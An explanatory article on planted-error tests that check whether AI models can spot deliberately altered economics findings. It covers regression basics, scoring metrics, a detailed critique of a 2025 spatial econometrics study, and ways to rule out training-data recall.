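# Testing AI evaluators with deliberately altered economics findings: how the test is built, scored and misread

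## What the test is and the ideas it rests on

A planted-error test checks whether an AI system, called the evaluator, can tell sound research from unsound research. Researchers plant an error by changing something in a published finding so that it should no longer make sense, then see whether the evaluator objects. They also show it the unchanged version to check that it doesn't object to everything. The evaluator is usually a large language model (a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to answer questions in prose) or a product built on one.

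Interest in these tests comes from peer review, in which journals ask other experts to examine a manuscript before publication. AI tools have begun to do some of this work, and editors who rely on them want to know what they miss. The American Economic Association has adopted one such tool for technical checks at its journals, as Rousseau (2026) announced in *Annual Elections and Other Announcements*.

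Economics suits the test because many of its findings can be reduced to a table of numbers whose direction a reader can compare with theory. Arbia, Morandini and Nardelli (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Capabilities in Assessing Spatial Econometrics Research*, applied the test to studies of data in which location matters. Their evaluators read short summaries instead of whole papers. An original summary gives a study's aim, variables and results as published. The altered summary, which some authors call "counterfactual", is the same text with a result deliberately changed.

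### One table in two versions

Suppose a researcher has records of 2,000 house sales around a chemical plant that pollutes the air, and wants to know how much more buyers pay to live further away from it. Simply comparing near houses with far ones could mislead, since the far houses may also be bigger. Regression is the usual remedy. It fits an equation that predicts one quantity, the dependent variable, from several others, the independent or explanatory variables:

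price = constant + b₁ × distance + b₂ × floor area + b₃ × age + b₄ × garage + error

The error term is the part of the outcome that the listed variables don't explain. A regression table reports the fitted numbers. Here is an invented table, with the altered version beside it.

| Explanatory variable | Original summary | Altered summary |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to plant (km) | 6.2\*\*\* (1.5) | −6.2\*\*\* (1.5) |
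| Floor area (per 10 m²) | 14.8\*\*\* (0.9) | 14.8\*\*\* (0.9) |
| Age of house (years) | −0.7\*\*\* (0.2) | −0.7\*\*\* (0.2) |
| Garage (1 = yes, 0 = no) | 4.1 (3.6) | 4.1 (3.6) |
| Constant | 95.0\*\*\* (12.0) | 95.0\*\*\* (12.0) |

*Dependent variable: sale price in thousands of dollars. Standard errors in parentheses. Three asterisks: p-value below 0.01.*

The number multiplying each variable is its coefficient, the predicted change in price when that variable rises by one unit and the others stay the same. In the original summary, a house one kilometre further from the plant sells for $6,200 more than a house of the same size and age with the same parking. A coefficient's sign gives the direction of the relationship and its size gives the magnitude, according to Princeton University Library's *Interpreting Regression Output*. The minus sign on age means that each extra year lowers the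 price by $700.

A different sample of 2,000 sales would have produced slightly different coefficients. The standard error, in parentheses, estimates how much a coefficient would vary from sample to sample. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Reading a Regression Table* gives the common rule of thumb that, in a reasonably large sample, a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the coefficient. For distance, the interval is 3.2 to 9.2, well above zero. Dividing the coefficient by its standard error gives the t-statistic, here about 4.1. Software uses this to calculate the p-value, the probability of a t-statistic at least that far from zero if the true coefficient were zero. When the p-value falls below a conventional threshold (10%, 5% or 1%), economists call the coefficient statistically significant and mark it with asterisks. Significance does not measure importance,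 because a tiny effect can be highly significant if the data estimate it precisely enough.

Published tables look much like this one. Data 88E's *Reading Economics Papers* uses a table by the economist David Card as a teaching example. In it, the coefficient on years of schooling is 0.100, with 0.001 beneath it. The dependent variable is the logarithm of hourly earnings, so each further year of schooling goes with roughly 10% more pay. The 0.001 means there is very little uncertainty about that figure.

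The garage coefficient, by contrast, has an interval from about −3 to 11, so these data cannot settle whether a garage adds to the price. EGAP gives a real example from a field experiment with election observers in Ghana. The estimated effect of an observer on ballot stuffing was −0.037, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.01, so observers may have cut ballot stuffing by as much as nine percentage points or raised it by as much as one. Such coefficients are poor choices for a planted-error test. Reversing the sign on the garage would give the evaluator almost nothing to object to, because the data were already compatible with a modest negative value.

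Reversing the sign on distance creates a different kind of error. In the altered summary, each kilometre away from the plant lowers the house price by $6,200, and the whole confidence interval is below zero. This implies that buyers pay more to live where the air is worse. The numbers are still consistent with each other, because the t-statistic is now −4.1 and the asterisks are still correct. To object, an evaluator has to use knowledge about house buyers that the table does not contain.

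### Where an expected sign comes from

The evaluator has to bring in a simple piece of economic theory. Most people choosing between two otherwise identical houses prefer the one with cleaner air and bid more for it, so prices should rise with distance from the source of pollution. Theory predicts a positive sign when an argument like this determines the direction of the effect before anyone looks at the data, though it rarely determines the size.

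In *Environmental Health Risks and Housing Values*, Currie, Davis and colleagues (2015) argue that a new plant may raise wages throughout the local labour market, but its noise and fumes affect the people next door. Comparing houses close to a plant with houses slightly further away therefore cancels out the wage benefit and isolates the effect of the nuisance. They studied more than 1,600 openings and closings of plants that emit toxic pollutants in five US states, and found that house prices within half a mile fell by about 11% after a plant opened.

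The invented example has real support, but that support depends on details a summary could easily leave out. *Systematic Variation in Waste Site Effects on Residential Property Values*, which pools 727 estimates from 83 studies, reports that severely contaminated waste sites strongly reduce nearby property values, while non-hazardous sites have no effect on average. If the summary had mentioned only "a waste site", the reversed sign would be a much weaker error. Currie and colleagues could also treat wages as equal near and far from a plant because all their houses lay within two miles of one. In a sample covering a whole region, distance from the plant might also mean distance from jobs, and a negative coefficient would be less absurd.

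Economists also get "wrong" signs in honest work, often enough that *Oh No! I Got the Wrong Sign! What Should I Do?* (Kennedy, 2005) catalogues the ways it happens. In one of Kennedy's cases, again about houses, a researcher regresses price on floor area, number of bathrooms and whether the house has a family room, and finds a negative coefficient on the family room. The negative sign makes sense because, with floor area held constant, a family room takes space from other rooms, which buyers may value more.

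Kennedy advises treating a significantly wrong sign as a failed test of the model. Something in the theory, interpretation, data or estimation needs another look, and the sign alone does not show which. This seems the right standard for an evaluator too. An evaluator given the altered house-price table should say that the distance coefficient has an unexpected sign and needs an explanation, but it need not call the result impossible.

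### Why plant an error

It is hard to judge an AI reviewer by comparing its reviews with those of human experts, because the experts disagree so much. Welch's *Referee Recommendations* (2014) analysed recommendations at eight prominent economics and finance journals and one conference. It found that the part of a recommendation peculiar to the individual referee was about twice as important as the part that referees of the same paper shared. Some referees were more generous than others, and they also often ranked the same papers differently. In 2021 the machine learning conference NeurIPS sent a set of submissions to two separate committees, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that 50.6% of the papers one committee accepted were rejected by the other.

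Reviews are also incomplete. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a set of human reviews for grading AI reviewers, pooled the comments of several reviewers on each paper, which raised the number of comment categories covered from 5.10 to 9.23. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) compares a model with paid experts on economics and social-science papers, while treating the experts as a "high-quality but noisy" signal. That is a sensible way to study overall judgment. It is less suited to error-finding, because if the model raises a problem that no human mentioned, it may have invented the problem or it may have read more carefully.

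A test could instead use papers that their authors have withdrawn, which contain real errors. But retraction notes often don't specify the exact error, as Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) point out in *FLAWS*, a test built on 713 errors planted in machine-learning papers. Finding the errors by hand is also slow.

When a test uses planted errors, its designer knows what changed and where, and so can tell when a reviewer has missed one. Litvak (2026) chose the method for this reason in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, putting 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The papers presumably also had flaws of their own that nobody had catalogued, so he could not say whether the AI reviewers' many other comments were right or wrong.

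### Counting the outcomes

Each item in the test carries a label, the answer that the designers count as correct. In the simplest design the label is "unsound" for every altered summary and "sound" for every original. The evaluator either flags an item or passes it, which makes four possible outcomes. Suppose it reads 20 altered summaries and the 20 originals they came from:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
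|---|---|---|---|
| Altered summaries | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Original summaries | 2 | 18 | 20 |

The detection rate is the share of altered items that the evaluator flags, here 8 out of 20, or 40%. The false alarm rate is the share of unaltered items that it flags, here 2 out of 20, or 10%. Measuring discrimination, the ability to separate the two kinds of item, requires both rates. An evaluator that flagged 18 of the 20 altered summaries and 18 of the 20 originals would have a 90% detection rate but no discrimination.

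Many studies report precision, recall and F1 instead. All three require a decision about which class to call positive. If "unsound" is positive, precision is the share of flagged items that really were altered, 8 out of 10, and recall is simply the detection rate. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean sits closer to the lower of the two numbers than an ordinary average would, so high precision cannot fully make up for poor recall. But one can just as well call "sound" the positive class. Precision then becomes the share of passed items that were originals, and recall the share of originals that the evaluator passed. The answers stay exactly as they were, and the scores change a good deal:

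| | "Unsound" as positive | "Sound" as positive |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 8/10 = 0.80 | 18/30 = 0.60 |
| Recall | 8/20 = 0.40 | 18/20 = 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.53 | 0.72 |

An evaluator can miss most of the planted errors and still score an F1 of 0.72, because F1 ignores the negative items that the evaluator classified correctly. The choice of positive class determines which items count as negative, so a reader cannot tell what an F1 score measures without knowing which class is positive.

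Precision also depends on the mix of items. If the test includes 180 more originals and the evaluator behaves the same way, it will raise about 20 false alarms instead of 2. Precision for "unsound" then drops from 80% to 29%, while the detection and false alarm rates stay the same.

Some tests fill in only part of the table; Litvak's measured only detection. His best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting, caught 71 of the 100 errors and made 512 comments. The weakest, a commercial tool named Reviewer3, caught 30 and made 125 comments. Systems that caught more errors generally also commented more, so without a false alarm rate it is hard to say how much of the lead comes from skill and how much from making more comments. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) also gave their systems a clean copy of each paper and reported false-positive rates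 below 10% for most of them. They checked the objections to the clean copies and counted only the unfounded ones as false positives, so these rates are not the share of clean papers flagged.

### Three claims a good score might support

The most modest claim is that the evaluator notices the change. This requires only a detection rate reliably above the false alarm rate, but small tests can fail to show even that. In the example, the rates are 40% and 10%, yet scattering ten flags at random over the forty summaries would produce a gap at least that wide, in either direction, about one time in fifteen.

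A stronger claim is that the evaluator detects the change through economic reasoning. But it could get the house-price table right in easier ways. The original study may have been in the model's training data, so the model could recall that the coefficient was positive without reasoning about house buyers. Or the altered summary may still state its aim as measuring "the premium buyers pay for distance", and the evaluator need only compare that phrase with the minus sign. An evaluator that tends to flag negative coefficients would also score well if the designers mostly turned positive signs into negative ones.

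A journal cares most about whether the evaluator would catch errors in real papers. The test can show this only if the planted errors resemble the mistakes economists actually make, and Litvak concedes that nobody knows how common each kind of mistake is in his own field. A real author with a negative coefficient on distance would probably also have written a paragraph explaining it away, and the evaluator would have to catch the error despite that explanation. Some mistakes leave nothing odd on the page. Every system Litvak tried missed the same seven of his 100 errors, and in all seven he had deleted necessary information. The house-price equivalent is a regression that omits floor area. The coefficient on distance would absorb part of the effect of larger houses and could have exactly the sign that theory predicts.

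## A worked case: the 2025 spatial econometrics study

Arbia and colleagues tested whether a language model could act as a first "sense check" on the economics of a results table. This is a much narrower job than refereeing a paper, since the models were not asked to assess novelty or the choice of research design. The researchers still expected the task to be hard for the models, because interpreting results in spatial econometrics takes specialist knowledge.

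Ordinary regression treats each house sale as separate from the rest. In practice, prices on one street depend partly on prices in the next. A spatial lag model allows for this by adding the neighbours' outcomes to the equation:

price = constant + ρ × (average price of neighbouring houses) + b₁ × distance + b₂ × floor area + error

The coefficient ρ (rho) measures how strongly a house's price follows the prices of nearby houses. When one house gains value, its neighbours' prices rise, which raises its own price further, so the other coefficients, including b₁, measure only the initial effect. If b₁ is 3.1 and ρ is 0.5, an extra kilometre between every house and the plant raises prices by 3.1 / (1 − 0.5) = 6.2 thousand dollars, twice the coefficient in the table.

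A spatial Durbin model also includes the neighbours' characteristics. The coefficients on a property's own floor area and on its neighbours' floor area, for example, can have opposite signs, so the evaluator has to combine them before deciding whether the overall effect makes sense.

### From 28 papers to pairs of summaries

The 28 papers appeared between 2005 and 2024 in four journals: *Papers in Regional Science*, *Spatial Economic Analysis*, the *International Regional Science Review* and the *Journal of Applied Econometrics*. Each had to use an established spatial model to reach an economic conclusion and include a detailed table of coefficients with p-values, standard errors or significance stars. Arbia and colleagues excluded theoretical papers and simulation studies, then chose by hand the table with each paper's main findings.

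Their summaries contain the research aim, a description of every variable in the table, and the table itself. They leave out the title, authors, journal and all references, as well as the original authors' interpretation of their results, so an evaluator never sees text explaining away an odd coefficient.

To make the altered summaries, they edited the tables by hand. They reversed the signs of key coefficients or changed the statistical significance of variables that matter most to the theory, and they kept the aim and the variable descriptions as they were. The paper prints no example of a pair, but an invented one shows the two kinds of edit:

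| Explanatory variable | Original | Sign reversed | Significance removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring prices (ρ) | 0.50\*\*\* | 0.50\*\*\* | 0.50\*\*\* |
| Distance to plant (km) | 3.1\*\*\* | −3.1\*\*\* | 3.1 |
| Floor area (per 10 m²) | 14.2\*\*\* | 14.2\*\*\* | 14.2\*\*\* |

Making a coefficient insignificant contradicts theory much less than reversing its sign, because a small or noisy sample can easily hide a real preference. Arbia and colleagues do not report how many coefficients they changed in each table, or how many tables received each kind of edit, so readers cannot tell whether a model that missed an altered summary missed an obvious contradiction or a slight one. The labels also rest on the strong assumption that every published table agrees with economic theory.

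### The two prompts

Each evaluator worked in two steps. In the first, it received a prompt beginning "You are an expert in applied econometrics and spatial economics" and had to write an assessment. The model had to interpret the most relevant parameters, assess whether the specification was economically meaningful and whether the signs and significance of the coefficients agreed with theory, and point out any inconsistencies or surprises.

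The designers altered signs and significance, the same features the model was told to check. The study therefore measures how well a model checks them when told to, which is presumably easier than noticing a problem unprompted.

The second prompt asks the model to condense its assessment by saying whether the choice of variables makes economic sense, whether the significant coefficients make economic sense, and whether the work is suitable for publication in the journal. The model replies with a JSON object, a machine-readable list of named values, giving 1 for yes and 0 for no.

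Arbia and colleagues put the written assessment first partly to encourage more thorough reasoning before the verdict. They acknowledge that the verdict loses much of the assessment's nuance. A model might flag the reversed sign in writing but still judge that the coefficients make sense on balance and answer 1, which would be scored as a miss.

Another problem with the publication question is that the prompt requires the model to apply "the standards of the Journal", but the summary contains no journal name and little beyond a table. A strict referee could reasonably reject every summary in the set, published or altered. Arbia and colleagues concede that a summary alone is a limited basis for judging suitability.

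### Reconstructing the sample

Two versions of 28 papers would make 56 summaries, but the study's statistical tables imply 58.

The evidence comes from an analysis of variance (ANOVA), which divides the variation in a set of results among its possible sources. The results here are the models' answers, each correct or incorrect. Some of the variation comes from differences between models, some from differences between summaries, and some from particular combinations of the two, which statisticians call the interaction. The rest is variation between repeated runs of the same model on the same summary.

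The degrees of freedom for models or summaries equal the number of categories minus one. The nine models have 8. The summaries have 57, so there must have been 58 of them. (The published tables label the summaries row "model", while the text calls it "paper".) The interaction should then have 8 × 57 = 456, and it does.

The number of runs follows from the remainder. There are 58 × 9 = 522 combinations of summary and model, and a combination with r runs contributes r − 1 degrees of freedom:

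522 × (r − 1) = 4,698, so r = 10

That makes 5,220 answers in all, or 580 for each model. With 56 summaries and ten runs, the remainder would have been 4,536.

The rates of malformed answers, which Arbia and colleagues report separately, also imply a total of 580, because each corresponds to a whole number of answers out of 580. The lowest, 0.17%, is one answer, and the highest, 13.62%, is 79. With a total of 560, one malformed answer would be 0.18%.

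Arbia and colleagues do not explain the two extra summaries or state the number of runs. The simplest guess is a 29th pair, though 28 originals and 30 altered versions would also fit the totals. Two summaries out of 58 can't change the scores much, but anyone who wants to repeat the study needs to know which summaries it used.

The ten runs also show how consistent the verdicts were. On the coefficient question, two runs of the same model on the same summary would disagree about 18% of the time, with one right and the other wrong. This estimate is twice the leftover variation per degree of freedom.

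### The scores

The positive class in this study is "sound", so a model that approves most of the published results has high recall. Each cell below gives precision, recall and F1, in that order.

| Model | Variable choice | Coefficients | Publication | Overall F1 | Malformed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.00 / 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.75 / 0.89 / 0.81 | 0.76 / 0.89 / 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.52% |
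| o1 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.67 / 0.97 / 0.80 | 0.63 / 0.97 / 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.34% |
| DeepSeek-Chat-V3 | 1.00 / 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.76 / 0.87 / 0.81 | 0.78 / 0.66 / 0.72 | 0.84 | 1.21% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 1.00 / 0.97 / 0.98 | 0.52 / 0.95 / 0.67 | 0.50 / 0.99 / 0.66 | 0.77 | 13.62% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.00 / 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.79 / 0.59 / 0.68 | 0.78 / 0.48 / 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.17% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.00 / 0.97 / 0.98 | 0.78 / 0.65 / 0.71 | 0.79 / 0.43 / 0.55 | 0.75 | 2.93% |
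| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 1.00 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.85 / 0.42 / 0.56 | 0.71 / 0.21 / 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.34% |
| Grok-2 | 1.00 / 0.97 / 0.99 | 0.78 / 0.46 / 0.58 | 0.76 / 0.11 / 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.00 / 0.85 / 0.92 | 0.84 / 0.45 / 0.59 | 0.91 / 0.03 / 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.52% |

All nine models did well on variable choice, where precision was certain to be perfect because the edits didn't change the variables. On the other two questions, they differed enormously in how often they said yes. OpenAI's o1 judged 97% of the published results suitable for publication, compared with 3% for DeepSeek-R1. The small DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B approved almost everything, sound or not, and still came fourth overall because an F1 score computed this way favors lenient evaluators.

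Overall accuracy is easier to interpret. Arbia and colleagues do not report it, but it can be calculated from their ANOVA. When each answer counts as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, the total variation equals N × p × (1 − p), where N is the number of answers and p is the share that were right. For the coefficient question, the published components add up to about 1,106 and N is 5,220, so p is about 0.70. The same calculation gives 0.62 for publication and 0.94 for variable choice. Random guessing would have given 0.50. Across the nine models, the judgments that depended on the planted errors were better than guesswork, but not by a wide margin.

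Most malformed answers had missing fields or broke the required format. Arbia and colleagues report that smaller models produced more of them, and they resent some queries to reduce the problem. Their ANOVA apparently counts malformed answers as wrong. On that assumption, the variation between models calculated from the recall figures for variable choice is about 15.8, close to the published 15.6. Excluding malformed answers reduces it to about 8.9. So a good part of the apparent difference between models on the easiest question reflects how well they followed the answer format.

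### Where the 0.87 comes from

Arbia and colleagues write in their abstract that language models "can expertly assess the coherence of variable choices", and support this with GPT-4o's overall F1 score of 0.87. But 0.87 is the average of its scores on all three questions, which were 0.98 on variable choice and 0.81 and 0.82 on the other two.

The body of the paper is also inconsistent about how this figure was calculated. According to a caption, the overall scores are averages across the three questions, but according to the text, they were calculated from pooled counts of right and wrong answers. Only averaging matches the published scores. DeepSeek-R1 has an overall precision of 0.92 and an overall recall of 0.45. If these came from pooled counts, its overall F1 would be their harmonic mean, 0.60. The published figure is 0.53, the average of its F1 scores on the three questions (0.92, 0.59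 and 0.07). The other eight models fit the same pattern, allowing for rounding.

A reader who knows only the abstract will underrate GPT-4o on variable choice, but this error does little harm. More seriously, a third of every overall score comes from a question that the planted errors could not affect. Without that question, GPT-4o's score drops only from 0.87 to about 0.82, but DeepSeek-R1's drops from 0.53 to 0.33.

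### How the authors read the results

Arbia and colleagues conclude that language models are good at surface-level checks but much less reliable on judgments that need deeper economic reasoning. They think the models could assist in peer review, with humans still in charge. The ordering of the three questions partly supports their conclusion about the models' abilities. However, variable choice was easy partly because the right answer was always yes, so a model could score perfectly by always answering yes, without using any economics.

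Arbia and colleagues also look for explanations in how developers built the models. They suggest that GPT-4o's "unified" architecture, which handles text, images and audio in one network, might help it combine information, and that o1's training in step-by-step reasoning might help with the harder questions. DeepSeek-R1 also had reasoning training but finished last. They suggest that its fine-tuning (the later training that shapes how a model responds) suited this task less well than DeepSeek-Chat-V3's chat-oriented tuning.

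These two DeepSeek models are the most closely matched in the study, since both have 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. On coefficients, the chat model had an F1 of 0.81 and DeepSeek-R1 had 0.59. But DeepSeek-R1 had higher precision, at 0.84 compared with 0.76. It approved fewer published tables and also fewer altered ones, so at least part of the F1 gap reflects a stricter standard. The other models differ in size, training and design all at once, and nine models are far too few to separate the effects of each.

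Arbia and colleagues most emphasize the interaction between model and summary, meaning that which model did best depended heavily on which summary it was reading. They infer that no model is best everywhere and that journals might use different models for different kinds of paper. The interaction is large, accounting for 38% of all the variation in correctness on the coefficient question, compared with about 20% for differences between summaries and about 4% for differences between models.

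But the ANOVA treats the original and altered versions of a paper as two unrelated summaries, which makes the interaction hard to interpret. Suppose one model approves everything and another rejects everything. The first is right about every original and wrong about every altered version, and the second is the reverse. Neither can tell the two versions apart, and their average accuracy is the same. The ANOVA would still show a huge interaction, even though the subject of the papers had no effect on either model's answers.

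The actual models differed in this way, as the publication scores of o1 and DeepSeek-R1 show. A rough estimate from the published precision and recall figures, assuming half the summaries were altered, is that differences in leniency account for about half of the interaction on coefficients and about four-fifths of it on publication. The rest may well reflect models' strengths on particular papers, but the case for matching models to types of paper is much weaker than the headline statistics suggest. An analysis with separate factors for the paper and its version would have distinguished the two explanations.

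The very small p-values need similar care. For all three questions, every source of variation was significant at the 0.1% level. The test compares each difference with the variation between repeated runs, so it shows that the pattern would probably recur if the same models read the same summaries again. Running the models ten times on a summary doesn't increase the sample of 28 papers, which limits how well the results carry over to other spatial studies.

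Arbia and colleagues describe their results as a snapshot, limited because they used summaries and altered them in a particular way. They recommend further tests with full papers and with questions about statistical method, data and novelty.

### Models from early 2025

The nine models were current when Arbia and colleagues posted the study on 4 June 2025, but AI has advanced considerably since then. No one appears to have published a rerun with 2026 models.

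The study is already difficult to repeat exactly. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet as retired from the company's own platforms on 19 February 2026, and acknowledges that such retirements make models unavailable to researchers for comparative studies. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o, the study's top scorer, for outside developers on 14 January 2027. Researchers can still run the Llama and DeepSeek models themselves because the weights are downloadable.

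The scores are therefore most useful as evidence of what the test's questions measure and how a model's leniency affects the results. Evidence of present ability has to come from newer tests, such as Litvak's, which use different papers and errors. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) planted one flaw in each of 200 recent articles from science and medical journals, and four current models detected between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. When the same models reviewed the unaltered articles, they recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% to 100% of them, depending on the model, so evaluators still differ in severity about as widely as in 2025.

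## Choosing papers, writing summaries and ruling out recall

The designer of a planted-error test has to choose the papers and how much of each to show the evaluator. These choices limit what a good score can mean, because the evaluator's training data may include the papers.

### Journals and years

Arbia and colleagues chose papers from four established journals. They label every published result as sound, and that label is more likely to be right for papers that passed demanding peer review. But well-regarded papers are also cited, taught and posted online more often, so they are more likely to be in a model's training data.

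If the papers come from obscure journals, the models may not know them, but more of the "sound" originals will have real faults. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) asked four models to rate anonymised economics papers on a six-point scale, from definite rejection to acceptance without changes. Papers from unranked journals scored about 0.8 to 1.2 points lower than papers from the top 25 journals in the sample, though the models never saw the journals' names. In a planted-error test, such low scores would raise the false alarm rate, and the designer could not tell whether the evaluator was too strict or the papers were weak.

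Publication dates matter mainly because a model may recall papers from its training data. Arbia and colleagues used papers from as far back as 2005, so most were probably public before developers finished collecting training data for the nine models. Arbia and colleagues report no check for recall.

### Summary or full text

The papers in Pataranutaporn and colleagues' sample averaged about 12,300 words. A summary of a few hundred words is much easier to control, and the designer has to change the result in only one place.

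The summaries leave out most of what a referee would use to judge a surprising result. They omit the identification strategy, the feature of the data or design that lets researchers read a coefficient as cause and effect. Without it, a reader of Currie and colleagues' results could not know that the houses near a plant and those further away shared a labour market. The summaries also omit the data source, so an evaluator can't tell whether the 2,000 house sales came from one suburb or a whole region.

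Summaries also leave out a paper's explanation for an unexpected sign. In Kennedy's example, a family room lowers the price of a house because it takes space from other rooms. A published paper would explain this, but a summary would show only a negative coefficient on something buyers like. An evaluator could reasonably object to that coefficient, and the test would record a false alarm. Leaving out explanations also makes altered summaries easier to catch, because they contain no defense of the wrong sign.

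Summaries also rule out errors made by deleting text. Litvak found his first set of planted errors too basic, since the models caught nearly all of them, and he had to delete text from the papers to make harder ones. But if a summary doesn't mention how the researchers chose their sample, the evaluator can't tell whether the researchers or the test designer left this out.

Evidence on how much the missing text matters is mixed, partly because the tasks differ. In *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026), the correlation between a model's ranking of papers and human reviewers' was 0.04 to 0.10 higher when the model had the full text instead of the abstract. Pataranutaporn and colleagues varied how much of each paper one model, Gemma, could read. Its ratings barely differed between strong and weak journals when it had 1% of the text or less, but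 differed clearly when it had half or more.

In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave a model the data behind published studies and asked it to re-estimate a stated finding. With the full paper, its estimate came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect in 24% of studies, almost the same as the 22% with only the abstract. But that model could run its own analysis, which an evaluator reading a summary cannot do.

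A model given the full text may not use it. In one example from *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?* (2025), a model gave essentially the same answers whether it had the full paper or only the title and abstract.

None of these experiments reversed the sign of a finding, and the study design and the authors' reasoning probably matter more when the sign is reversed. A sensible compromise is to add a few sentences on the data and identification strategy to each summary but leave out the authors' interpretation. The test designer could also write a plausible explanation for the altered sign and measure how much detection falls.

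### What to strip out

Titles and discussion sections often state the direction of the result, which would give the altered sign away.

Names cause a different problem, which Pataranutaporn and colleagues measured. They took 330 economics papers, three from each of 110 journals, and made 27 versions of each. One version had no author information, ten carried the name of one of the most prominent economists (five men and five women), and ten carried a randomly generated name. The other six carried an institution, from MIT and Harvard to the University of Cape Town and Chulalongkorn University in Thailand. Each of the four models rated each version once.

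GPT-4o mini rated papers by famous men about 0.39 points higher than the same papers without names. That is more than the gap between its ratings for papers from the top 25 journals and papers from journals ranked 51st to 75th. Gemma and Llama also favoured famous economists, but Claude 3.5 Haiku did not. The three models that did gave famous women a smaller boost than famous men. Random names made no detectable difference, so the models were responding to reputation. All four rated papers higher when they came from MIT or Harvard, and Gemma gave lower ratings to papers from all three universities outside the United States and Britain.

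In a planted-error test, both versions of a paper would carry the same famous name, and the evaluator would probably judge both more leniently, lowering both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. A reader might then conclude that the errors in famous economists' papers were harder to find. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be less influenced by names, but removing names has almost no downside for the test.

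Models can sometimes identify a paper's author without having seen the paper in training. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave models only a title and abstract and asked which of five specialists was the author. The best model was right 42% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Twenty human researchers were right 11% of the time, which is worse than guessing and makes them a doubtful baseline. The papers were newer than the models' training data, so the clues must have come from the topic and how it was framed. A summary without a title offers fewer clues, but its aim, list of variables and exact coefficients can still be distinctive.

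### How memory distorts the score

Memory of a paper can raise or lower an evaluator's detection rate. An evaluator that was trained on the house-price study can catch the reversed sign by recalling the original result. But it might also recall the original so strongly that it misreads the altered table's negative coefficient as positive and misses the error.

The second effect may be less common than it sounds. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced familiar facts in documents with fictitious ones. Models answered questions about the changed documents less accurately, but their wrong answers rarely matched the original facts, so familiarity seems to interfere with reading in some less direct way.

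The test needs to exclude memory of the paper under review, but evaluators can legitimately draw on their memory of other papers. A referee ought to know the literature, and the single models that Zubeldia and colleagues tested without tools could catch planted citation errors only by remembering other papers. The designer should also switch off web search, because otherwise the evaluator can look up the original table.

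Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, call their general condition for trusting a model's score "no training leakage". A score on a sample of texts shows how the model would do on the texts the researcher cares about only if the sampled texts were no more likely than those texts to be in its training data, or if having been there made no difference to its performance. They compare a violation to omitted variable bias, the problem with a house-price regression that leaves out floor area. When training data overlaps with the test, the score partly reflects memory.

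The condition comes from work on forecasting from text, but it also applies here because the evaluator predicts a label from a summary. It also shows why random sampling isn't enough. If a researcher draws economics papers at random from those published between 2000 and 2020, the condition holds for that body of work. The score is then a valid estimate of how the model does on papers it may have already seen, but a journal editor wants to know how it does on new submissions, which it has never seen.

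### Using papers newer than the model

The most direct remedy is to use papers that appeared after every model's training cut-off, the date at which its training data ends. Cut-offs do seem to limit what models can recall. In *MemTrial* (2026), a study of models choosing investments, models given only a date could recall asset returns from before their cut-offs but hardly any from afterwards. They still had an advantage in the earlier period when the dates were hidden, which is another reason to doubt that removing a paper's title prevents recall.

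Economics papers often circulate as working papers for years before journal publication, so a 2026 article may have been in a model's training data since 2023. *Simulating Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2024) reports a better check than the journal date, confirming that no version of its new papers had been public before December 2023. Only five papers qualified. On one version of the task, the model scored 60.2% on these and 66% on 15 older papers. On another, it scored 66.7% on the new papers and 47.9% on the older ones. Five new papers are too few to show whether recall affected the scores.

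Even with a large sample, comparing accuracy on new and old papers may not rule out recall, because the new papers may be easier or harder than the old ones. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) treats higher accuracy on 2024 papers than on earlier ones as evidence against memorisation. This is some evidence, but the 2024 experiments may also have had more predictable results.

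*Reading or Remembering?* (2026) avoids this by comparing models instead of papers. It uses a family of economic forecasting models that share the same design and size but have training data ending at successive dates. In the house-price example, a tester could give the same summary to two of these models, one with training data ending before the study became public and one with data ending after. If only the later model detected the reversed sign, recall would be a likely explanation, though its training data would also include other new work on house prices. However, these are research models, and a journal would probably want a more capable one.

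Ludwig and colleagues point out that developers of closed commercial models don't disclose the training data and may keep adjusting a model after release. They recommend using models with published weights, which cannot have learned from anything that appeared after the weights did. They also warn that test items sent to a closed model may end up in later training, so running a test can make it less reliable for future use.

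Another way to avoid recall is to use unpublished material. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) used private content in a graduate economics exam, a design that "sidesteps contamination rather than testing for it". A journal could do the same with manuscripts it has never published, if the authors agreed.

### Asking what the model remembers

If old papers are unavoidable, the designer can check for recall by showing the model each summary with the results removed, in a separate conversation, and asking it to name the paper and fill in the missing coefficient.

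A model's claim to remember a paper should count only if the model supplies something checkable, such as the authors' names, because models can invent details. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) describes models inventing detailed retraction notices for articles that had never been retracted, though such inventions were a small share of the answers.

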